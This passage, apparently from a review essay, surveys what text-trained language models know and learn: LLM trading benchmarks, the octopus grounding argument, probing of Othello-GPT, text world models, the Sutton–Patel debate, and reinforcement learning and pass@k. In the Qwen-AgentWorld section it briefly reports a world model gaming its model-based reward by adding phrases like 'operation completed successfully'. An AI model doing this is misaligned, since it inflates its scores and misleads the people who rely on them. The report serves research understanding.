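| FinMem, as originally reported | 61.8% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 23.3% |
| FinMem with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.2% | −20.1% | 12.8% |
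| FinAgent with GPT-4o | 27.4% | 25.7% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical forecast | 15.0% | 23.8% | −4.8% | 44.8% |
| Buying and holding | −20.5% | 43.1% | −13.3% | 21.2% |

Neither system was consistently better than the simple methods, and extending the period by two months changed their results substantially. Li and colleagues then tested strategies on data from 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks, including companies that had since left the market, and found that most of the reported advantage disappeared. The language models took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell.

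GPT-4o had probably read about much of this period in training. That leakage should have improved its results, so it can't explain why they were poor. But these are older models, and stronger ones may do better.

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) avoided leakage by testing 21 models on live prices and news for 50 days. Each model repeatedly divided its money among 15 US stocks and funds, or among bets on a prediction market, where people trade on questions such as whether there will be a recession. Models that ranked highly in general chat comparisons didn't necessarily earn more. Some models appeared to use new information to adjust their decisions.

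Yu and colleagues simulated the trades in *LiveTradeBench* and assumed they would be too small to affect prices. That assumption is realistic for a small investor in Nvidia shares, but it means the benchmark tests whether models can forecast and manage risk, not whether they can handle the market's response to their orders. Using real money, as in the Alpha Arena contest, makes little difference if the orders are tiny compared with daily volume.

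It is also hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran four agent designs with different language models on live stock and cryptocurrency markets. The agent's design, including how it handled risk and memory, affected the outcome more than the choice of model.

### What a short contest can show

Suppose a model is an excellent trader, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and annual volatility of 20%. Over a contest of 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, its expected gain above the interest rate is 4%, but luck typically adds or subtracts about 9%. The model would therefore earn less than a savings account in about one contest in three, and it would take roughly four years of results to distinguish its skill from luck with 95% confidence.

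Choosing the best performer makes this problem worse. If 21 models with the same volatility had no skill and traded independently, the best would still finish about 17% ahead on average. Real models often hold some of the same stocks, which would narrow the spread but also leave less independent evidence. With this much noise, we would also expect only a weak link between general ability and returns in *LiveTradeBench*, even if better models did trade better. Li and colleagues cite a general recommendation to test daily trading strategies on at least three years of data.

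The winner of Quantopian's first contest said in a comment on Wiecki and colleagues' study that he had chosen his stocks by searching the web for those that had performed best during the backtest period. His strategy did very well in the one-month contest and then "fell apart" when the market declined.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's objection that human approval slows a system down is especially strong in high-speed trading. If a person accounts for a share h of the delay in each decision and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

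1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If waiting for a person's approval accounts for half the time a trade takes, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.8, and reducing the rest to zero would only double the speed. A firm that competes over fractions of a second therefore can't have someone approve every trade. Gwern connects this with the collapse of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software caused ruinous losses in 2012. When few people are involved in each decision, they have difficulty finding and stopping a fault before the losses mount.

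This argument concerns how a system uses knowledge, not how it acquires it. A program may correctly predict that a price will rise in the next second, but the prediction is useless if a person takes five seconds to approve the order. More training data or practice wouldn't help. The program could also learn from orders a person had approved, since it would see the same prices and fills afterwards.

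How much speed matters depends on the strategy. An investor who plans to hold shares for a year loses little by thinking for an hour before buying. In the Tokyo data, orders worth 10% of daily volume took about 90 minutes to complete, so a person could approve the whole order and let the program send it in pieces. A firm that needs faster decisions can still set advance limits on what the program may buy and how much it may lose before it must stop.

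## What models trained on text alone know about the world

Language models learn mainly from what people wrote, much of it about things they had seen or tried, while search engines and trading programs learn from records of what people did. The best-known argument that such text can't teach a model what words mean uses a story about an octopus.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the link between the form of language, such as letters on a page, and something outside language, including what the speaker wants to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how each person replies to the other and eventually starts answering in place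 of one of them.

Small talk goes well, because the octopus has seen plenty of it. Then the other islander asks for help fending off a bear. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail, because it has no access to the things that words like "bear" refer to. They don't think seeing more messages would help, because people keep having new things to say about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

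Bender and Koller make the same argument about a model trained on any number of Java programs but never on what a program does with an input. It would be unfair to ask this model to run a program, and they say this is their point, because the data don't contain what the model would need.

Bender and Koller accept, as an exception, that a learner could work out what Java means from unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input, for example that add(2, 3) should return 5. But they count this as partial grounding, and they think a developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. That condition looks unnecessary for a model that predicts the next token, because it has to predict the 5 and will do this better across many tests if it calculates what the code returns. Ordinary text contains many similar pairings of an action and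 its result, such as a recipe's description of what happens to hollandaise at full heat.

The octopus argument is therefore strongest against a learner that gets only form, and much of what language models read contains more than form. The bear example is also a poor test of today's models, because people have written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.

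The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes several philosophical replies. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. We understand prime numbers, for example, without having seen one. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because we belong to a community with a history of using his name. A model that learns from the community's writing might be able to refer to him in the same way. Pavlick thinks researchers should settle the question empirically, by studying what models represent. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

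Bender and Koller also cite evidence about children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from brief interaction with a speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence that interaction helps children, who have only a few years to learn a language. It is weaker evidence about a model that reads more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it fits Reading 4 (text can teach the same thing, but less efficiently) at least as well as Reading 1.

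The dispute about meaning may matter less than it seems for a system that has to act. Bender and Koller accept that text models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning. They also say that if a program learned to translate accurately from form alone, that would suggest accurate translation doesn't require understanding. By that standard, a model could, without understanding its own instructions, correctly tell a cook how to rescue her sauce.

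### Looking for a board inside a network

Researchers can partly follow Pavlick's suggestion by using probes. As a network processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Suppose we want to know whether these numbers encode the contents of one square on a game board. We record the activations h for many positions in which we already know the answer, and train a small classifier to predict the answer from h. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score for each possible answer k,

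score_k = w_k · h + b_k

and picks the highest. Training adjusts only the probe's own numbers, w_k and b_k, and leaves the network as it was. If the probe is also right about new positions, the activations contain the information.

Probes can mislead in two ways. A complicated probe may compute the answer itself from simpler information, and the network may never use the information the probe finds. To check whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the network's output changes accordingly.

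The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap, so which moves are legal depends on what is on the board. Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, and it didn't play during training.

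The researchers found that probes could recover the whole board from the network's activations. When they changed the activations so that a disc appeared to have the other colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. This is strong evidence that the network had learned to keep track of the board and used that information to choose its predictions.

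One doubt remained, because these probes were not linear and might have worked out the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues largely removed it. They found that a linear probe also works if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. They could also edit the board with simple arithmetic,

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction in the activations that separates "mine" from "yours" for a given square, and α controls the size of the change. A linear probe for black and white had missed information that was there all along, so a failed probe may just mean that the researchers looked for the wrong variable.

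Othello is an easy case for passive learning because the list of moves determines the board, whereas most text describes its subject incompletely. A text about a kitchen, for example, leaves out most of what is in the kitchen. Language models still learn some spatial and temporal structure from text. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2, though this doesn't show that the model would use the coordinates to plan a journey.

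A 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that had further training after pretraining, gives better evidence that a model uses what it represents. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated features for possible rhyming words before starting the second line. Suppressing the planned word or inserting another changed the line, so the model was planning, though only about ten words ahead.

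### Accurate predictions from an impossible map

A network can predict well and still represent its world incoherently. Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 with networks trained on records of Manhattan taxi rides, with no ordinary text or images. The networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers forced them to take possible but unlikely detours. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

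Taxi drivers mostly take sensible routes. As a result, many different maps would predict their turns equally well, and a learner with a wrong map can do well until a road closes. Imitators have the same problem when they learn from an expert who rarely makes mistakes. This supports Reading 2, that the learner's knowledge is too inaccurate to act on.

A model does not always have to act in a world to learn its structure. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that had been trained on Othello games but had never played. The one trained on championship games failed their tests of coherence, while the one trained on random games passed. Random players reach many positions that a champion would avoid, so their games show much more of how Othello works. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that how much of the world's structure a model learns depends on how much of it the training data require.

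Varied training data may not be enough if a model can predict well using a rule that holds only in some cases. In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted trajectories accurately, but the force law they had implicitly learned didn't carry over to new physics problems as Newton's does.

Language models have similar gaps. A model may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent's name. If the prompt states the relationship, the model can reverse it, so the problem is how it stores what it learns in training. GPT-4, a 2023 model trained on more than text, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Later reasoning models do much better, though their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is. Other models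 have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to produce one. That looks like Reading 3, in which the system has the knowledge but doesn't use it.

### Colours, tastes and movements at second hand

Models trained on text alone might learn some concepts better than others. To test this, researchers compare models' ratings of words with people's. In the Glasgow norms, people rated thousands of words for qualities such as pleasantness. In the Lancaster norms, people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each sense and through movements of each part of the body.

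According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a 2025 comparison by Xu and colleagues found that models agreed well with people on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, and less well on those that do. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reported the same pattern. It compared models trained on language alone with models also trained on images, and concluded that language alone can teach concepts such as emotion but gives "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge". It also suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts, and that more sensory input might not improve them proportionally.

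These results are some of the best evidence that text leaves something out, but it is hard to draw conclusions about action from them. Someone can be wrong about how strongly people associate whisking with their arms and still know when to stop whisking. It would be more relevant to test whether a model knows how thick the sauce should be, or how much force cracks an egg without crushing it.

When people list the properties of abstract words such as "justice", they include bodily, emotional and social ones. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two experiments of this kind on 21 models and found a large, consistent difference between the models' answers and people's. It also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that correspond to sensory, emotional and social content, so those models may represent more of this content than their answers include. The 21 models included frontier models,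 which developers usually train on images and tool use as well as text, so the gap isn't specific to models trained on text alone.

People blind from birth show what humans can learn about colour from what others say. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. The blind participants had evidently learned more from conversation about how colour works than about which things have which colours.

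One possible reason is that people rarely mention the obvious. Bender and Koller make a similar point about text, where the frequency of words needn't match the frequency of things. Writers seldom describe a dog as four-legged, for example. The comparison with language models is limited, though, because blind people lack only one sense. They still handle bananas, move around among cars and can ask questions.

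A text-only model can also learn how colours relate to each other. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that such models arrange colour words in a way that partly matches how people perceive colours, with similar colours close together. The model would still need to learn which word refers to which colour, but a few examples might be enough. Patel and Pavlick tested this idea with directions by showing GPT-3, a text-trained model, a grid drawn in text characters and a few examples of terms such as "left" and "north". GPT-3 then applied other direction terms correctly, even when the researchers had rotated the whole grid. It failed when they scrambled the directions so that the terms no longer related to each other as they do in ordinary language.

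This result is important for Reading 1. GPT-3 couldn't have learned from its training which way was north on a rotated grid. But it had already learned how north relates to east, so it could work out all the directions from a couple of examples.

### Predicting what an action will do

An agent needs to know what its actions will cause, and a text world model predicts this in words. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model as a function that takes a state and a possible action and returns a description of the next state, such as the output of a command or the page that opens after a click. Ordinary text gives a language model some practice at this. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that predicting the next token can train several kinds of knowledge, depending on the text that comes before it. If a story says that a cook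 turned up the heat and then that the sauce curdled, the model practises predicting the effect of an action, but if the curdled sauce comes first, it practises working out what the cook did.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models predict the next state in five text environments. First, they tested existing models with either no examples or three examples from the environment. Then they trained two smaller models on recorded interactions. They used 40,000 recordings of GPT-4o acting as the agent, including its failures, for each of the first three environments in the table below, and 70,000 for WebShop. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 public examples, each with a single action.

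A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real next state exactly and was right about whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the strongest prompted model in most of the tests, and for one of the trained models.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training on recordings |
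|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

This compares two different models, not one model before and after training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much larger, and its developer had trained it on images and on tasks that involve acting, while Qwen2.5-7B had learned from text. The comparison still shows how much a small model can learn from recordings without ever acting itself.

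The scores without examples probably understate the models' knowledge. GPT-5 matched 13% of states in SciWorld, compared with 41% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, and three examples raised GPT-5's score to 49%. Three examples can't teach much science, but they show how the environment's replies are worded. The 0% for software tools also partly reflects wording, since the replies are long and open-ended. By a more lenient measure based on shared words, the trained model scored 79% and the prompted models between 6% and 14%.

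The near-perfect scores also need a caveat, because in ALFWorld and SciWorld the trained model received a full description of the starting state. That description could include things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The model had to learn how actions change a room, but it didn't have to guess what was in it.

#### Long sequences

Small errors could add up over many steps when a model bases each prediction on its previous ones. To measure this, Li and colleagues let agents carry out whole tasks inside the world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that planning in the simulation did not lower the success rate.

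With the trained Qwen model, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. If every wrong prediction in WebShop had ruined the run, and errors had been independent of each other, fewer than one in ten runs would have got through ten steps. Many errors must therefore have been harmless, such as a wrong word in a product description that the agent didn't need.

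In WebShop, the model's main problem was not knowing what the shop's search engine would return. With GPT-4o as the agent, the ratio was 0.56. Starting the simulation from the results of one real search raised the ratio to nearly 1. The model had learned how to get from a list of products to a purchase, but the list depended on the particular shop. This is another case of the narrow form of Reading 1.

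#### Off the recorded paths

In ALFWorld, agents' success rates in the trained world models' simulations stayed close to those in the actual environment, even with new layouts and types of room. The models were less reliable when agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. Weaker agents took actions that GPT-4o seldom took, and the models had few recordings of the results.

The researchers tested a remedy in SciWorld. They trained one world model on 4,000 recordings of GPT-4o and another on 1,000 recordings from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't one of the four, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded, so this was a change from about 6% of tasks to 10%, compared with 13% in the real environment. The average ratio for agents outside the training data rose from 0.83 to 0.91, although one agent's fell. Like the random Othello games, this suggests that a mixture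 of good and bad players teaches a passive learner more about the world than a good player alone.

An agent can also use a world model to avoid a mistake it can't undo. In WebShop, checking out ends the task. When agents first simulated the checkout and went ahead only if the simulation predicted success, all of them did better. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 35%. Allowing more checks sometimes helped less, and GPT-5 gained only half a point with 50.

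#### Ten million recordings

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, applies the same approach on a much larger scale. The team trained models on more than ten million recorded interactions, presented as text, from seven domains, including command lines, web searches and phone screens. The starting models had already received further training after pretraining, so these aren't strictly text-only models.

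On the team's own test, a second model compared each prediction with what happened and scored it out of 100. World-model training raised the larger model's score from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller one's from 47.7 to 56.4. GPT-5.4, a strong general model that hadn't had this training, scored 58.3.

Web search was by far the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8 compared with 68.5 for software engineering, and facts were the weakest part of the predictions. We would expect both results if models learn how environments work more easily than what is in them. When the final stage of training used only command-line tasks, scores improved by 11.5 points in software engineering and 11.8 in search, so some of what the models learned transferred.

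That final stage was reinforcement learning, but the model's only actions were its predictions, which changed nothing in a real terminal or browser. A second model scored most of them, and the world model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to raise its score. The team countered this partly by including rewards from programs that check whether a prediction is correct. One advantage of acting in a real terminal over being scored by a model is that such phrases don't change the result of a command.

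Recordings of people could cause a further problem, because people may act on knowledge that the recordings don't show. In *From Word to World*, by contrast, GPT-4o chose its actions from text that the world model could also see. A person who opens a file usually knows that it exists, so a model trained on such sessions may learn that files always open when someone tries to open them. If an agent then guesses a filename, the model might invent the file, much as the imitator in the game with two boxes predicted with certainty that it would find a prize.

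Despite its poor knowledge of the real web, the world model was useful for practising searches. The team used it to invent worlds with consistent facts, trained an agent to search them, and tested the agent on the real web. Its score rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the period compared. The team had the simulation withhold full answers, so the agent learned to open pages instead of relying on the summaries. In a separate test with software tools, simulated practice without such detailed instructions did not meaningfully improve performance. A text world model can apparently teach a method even when its facts are false, if the practice is well designed.

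### Reading the manual and playing

We can also give a model a manual and let it act, instead of asking it what an action would do. In *SPRING*, Yue Wu and colleagues (2023) did this with Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They gave GPT-4 a prompt containing the text of the paper that introduced the game and a description of what the player could see. At each step, GPT-4 answered a fixed series of questions about the situation and then chose an action. Without any training on the game, it did better than reinforcement-learning agents that had practised for a million steps.

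This is good evidence that reading can replace a lot of practice. But GPT-4 had further training after pretraining, and it may have read about similar games such as Minecraft. The researchers also supplied the questions and turned the game's pictures into words, which removed much of the difficulty of seeing and acting. Like the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained, GPT-4 could also see the result of each action before it chose the next.

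*From Word to World* also reports how well agents did in the real text environments when the researchers hadn't trained them there. GPT-5 completed 91% of tasks in ALFWorld, 68% in SciWorld and 51% in WebShop. GPT-4o completed 58%, 35% and 29%. Neither is a text-only model, and GPT-5's developer had trained it by reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute these results to learning from text alone.

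A model can complete tasks in an environment without being able to predict its states exactly. Without examples, GPT-5 predicted only 35% of ALFWorld states exactly, yet it completed nearly all the tasks. An agent that wants an apple from the fridge needs to know that opening the fridge will show what is inside, but it doesn't need to predict how the environment will word the list. It can also look at the result and correct itself. A low score for exact prediction is therefore weak evidence for Reading 2, at least when mistakes do little harm. Van Duijn and colleagues note that language-model agents struggle in longer games such as NetHack, where an agent has to keep track of where everything is. They suggest letting the agent keep a map or notes outside the model.

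### The missing comparison

An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets the kind of connection between words and events that the octopus lacked. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, but they point out that the feedback mostly arrives as more text in the prompt. It changes the model's parameters only if developers use the interaction for further training. To their knowledge, nobody has tested whether acting changes the internal representations that probes have found. They found almost no studies of what happens inside language-model agents while they interact.

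A test could borrow the design of the experiments with kittens and Atari games. Researchers would make three copies of a text-trained model. The first would act in an environment and train on the results, the second would train on recordings of the first, and the third would train on the same amount of ordinary text about similar environments. The researchers would then probe each copy for a map of the environment, edit any map they found, and see whether the copy's actions changed. If the first two copies had equally coherent maps and used them equally well, the recordings would explain the improvement. If only the first copy used its map, acting would have contributed something that the recordings didn't.

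## What a text-trained model gains from its own experience

Developers already let text-trained models act and then train them on the results, but researchers disagree about how much this adds. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make some of the largest claims for it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will eventually learn far more from their own interactions than from human data.

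Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can produce competent human-level performance at many tasks. They doubt that it can go much further, because existing records don't contain undiscovered theorems or technologies. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

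They also want rewards to come from results rather than people's advance opinions. If an expert judges cake recipes only by reading them, the agent never learns about good cakes that the expert underrates. It can learn about them if somebody bakes the cakes and says how they taste.

AlphaProof is good evidence that a system's own attempts can take it beyond the written record, though it started from human proofs and had a checker that made no mistakes, however many attempts it checked. Silver and Sutton's historical argument is weaker. They point out that an agent trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and that people progressed by running experiments. But Kepler worked out the planets' orbits largely from Tycho Brahe's observations, so although science needed new observations, the person who explained them didn't have to make them.

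### No goal and no ground truth

Sutton makes a more basic objection in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. He says a language model learns what a person did in a given situation, but nothing in that training defines the right thing to do. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward, and a world model's prediction is right if it comes true. He says language models "don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

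Patel objected that a language model does predict what comes next, because it predicts the next token and is updated when that prediction is wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it the model's action rather than the world's response.

This seems right about a chatbot's own replies, but less so about pretraining. Text includes both sides of a conversation, and a terminal log includes each command and the computer's response. A model that trains on the log has to predict the response too, and the response is something that actually happened. Pretraining does lack a goal, though, because its loss rewards a correct prediction that a sauce will curdle as much as a correct prediction that it won't.

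Sutton also says that language models don't change when something unexpected happens. That is true of a deployed model's parameters, but its behaviour can change because it also depends on the results in its prompt. His argument that the world is too big to teach an agent everything in advance is stronger. A new employee, for example, has to learn what their particular clients like. This argument is again the narrow form of Reading 1.

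In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation provides the starting point that reinforcement learning needs. A model that wrote random tokens would never solve an Olympiad problem, so it would never get a reward to learn from. He also calls imitation a kind of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. This comparison goes too far, because the model's predictions during imitation training don't change the text that comes next, but his main argument doesn't depend on it.

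Sutton and Patel both use Go as evidence. AlphaGo started with human games and became superhuman, and AlphaZero started with none and became stronger still. Sutton sees a pattern of methods built on human knowledge being overtaken. Patel concludes only that human data did no serious harm. Both readings are hard to generalise from because Go is so easy to simulate.

Patel and Sutton disagree partly about what they want to explain. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that Patel was thinking about science and engineering, while Sutton's model of intelligence was a human infant. Patel concedes that current models can't keep learning on the job, and expects that the systems that eventually replace them will probably follow Sutton's vision.

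### Knowing the strategy and pressing the wrong button

Even if pretraining gives a model useful knowledge, the model might not use it when it acts. Thomas Schmied and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), using Google's Gemma 2 models. In one task, the model repeatedly chose among ten buttons that gave random rewards with different averages. To do well, it had to try enough buttons to find a good one and then mostly stick with it.

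A standard solution gives each button a score that combines its average payout so far with a bonus for being little tested. One common version is

score = average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. Suppose that after 20 presses, button A has averaged 0.6 over 15 presses and button B has averaged 0.5 over 5. A's score is 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23 and B's is 0.5 + 1.09 = 1.59, so the player should press B, although A has paid better so far.

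The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out this kind of method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then it chose the button with the best average so far in 58% of cases and the button its own calculation recommended in only 21%.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations of Reading 3, because the same response contains both the correct answer and the wrong action. The models also stopped exploring early. With 20 buttons, even the better models left about 55% of them untried.

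Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller Gemma models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and the resulting payouts. After training, the 2-billion-parameter model tried a larger share of the buttons (up about 12 percentage points) and earned more, but it still explored too little. The 87% and 21% figures come from the largest model, so we can't tell how much the same training would have narrowed the gap between them.

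A simpler remedy worked better. When a program made the 27-billion-parameter model press every button once at the start, it came close to the standard method's performance without extra training. The model could evidently choose well once it had the information, but it didn't gather that information on its own. These are small models from 2024, and later ones have had far more training on tasks that involve acting.

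### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning could teach a model something new, or it could make the model more likely to do something it could already do occasionally. To distinguish these, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

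A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95⁹⁰) of solving it at least once in 90 independent attempts.

On a hypothetical test of ten problems, the model solves each problem 5% of the time before training. After training, it solves each of eight problems 60% of the time and never solves the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once, before training | Solved at least once, after training |
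|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 90 | 99% | 80% |

Training has made the model almost ten times better on a single attempt, but the untrained model catches up at about 32 attempts and then overtakes it.

Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but fewer when given many. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at finding solutions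 they could already produce.

Training might narrow what a model can do. A model usually learns nothing from a problem it solves only once in a thousand tries, because all its attempts during training are likely to fail. Meanwhile, training on the problems it does solve keeps changing the same parameters, which can make its rare solutions to other problems rarer.

#### Lucky guesses

A large number of attempts can make a base model look better than it is. Every answer on the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found correct solutions to most of the hard problems they examined. Programming tests are also much harder to pass by guessing. Even so, guessing could account for part of the base models'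 success on AIME.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues tried to remove this effect by counting an attempt as successful only if another language model judged its reasoning to be correct too. On AIME problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts they allowed. This result depends on the judge, which might be biased toward the trained model's clearer explanations.

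#### Training for longer

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt. Training helped most where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original model was already fairly good, the trained model's advantage shrank or disappeared as both models were given more attempts.

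This result is good evidence that a model can gain more than reliability from its own attempts. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to a model trained only on text written by people.

A controlled experiment from December 2025 helps explain why the results differ. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch on synthetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning raised success within 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were slightly too hard for the model. It could extend a skill to another kind of setting if about 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not if almost none did.

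Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question for large models. Morris and colleagues trained just 13 parameters, and their result fits Yue and colleagues' view, though training the whole model helped more. The most plausible answer at present is that reinforcement learning can build new combinations of skills if the model already has the individual skills and sometimes combines them correctly, but that many training runs only make old solutions more reliable.

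The distinction also matters less for long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 70% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises each step to 98%, it succeeds two times in three. Every step was already within its abilities, but an observer would say it had learned to do the task. An agent that sends e-mails or sells shares can't make 1,250 attempts and keep the best one. For such an agent, the base model's success rate when allowed many attempts mostly measures the abilities that training can build on.

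### Experience without reward

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn from the results of its actions when nobody scores them.

The researchers started with recordings of an expert. At each point in a recording, the model proposed several other actions, and a program carried them out and saved what happened. In a flight-booking task, for example, the model might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The researchers used these outcomes in two ways.

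In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the outcome of each action, which means lowering

L = −Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

where s is the situation, a the action and s′ what came next. It then learns to imitate the expert as usual, with the same parameters.

In *self-reflection*, the model compares the results of the expert's action with the results of its own and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. If it had clicked on a $30 shirt for a customer with a $20 budget, it would mention the budget in its explanation. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action from the original situation alone.

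The table gives success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the question-answering task, the figure measures how closely the answers match.

| Task | No training on the task | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0% | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 3.1% | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0% | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
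| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0% | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| SearchQA (answering by searching) | 21.0% | 41.0% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0% | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat imitation on every task, and did so with two other models as well. The average gain here is about 5 points for world modelling and 7 for self-reflection. World modelling helped most in the shop, where pages respond predictably, and self-reflection helped most where the agent had to satisfy several constraints at once.

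Most of the improvement over the untrained model still came from imitation, but the model's own experience could replace a lot of expert data. In WebShop, early experience plus an eighth of the expert recordings did better than imitation with all of them, and in ALFWorld half were enough. This is fairly direct evidence for Reading 4, that acting is the more efficient way to learn some things.

#### What made the difference

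To test whether the model benefited just from writing explanations, Zhang and colleagues also trained it on explanations it had written without seeing any outcomes. Its success rate in WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%, probably because the explanations contained invented facts that the outcomes would have corrected.

They also trained the model to prefer the expert's actions to its own without showing it the results of either. This raised WebShop success to 53.1%, compared with about 58% for the two main methods, and training soon became unstable. The model therefore seems to have benefited from seeing the results, not only from knowing which action the expert took.

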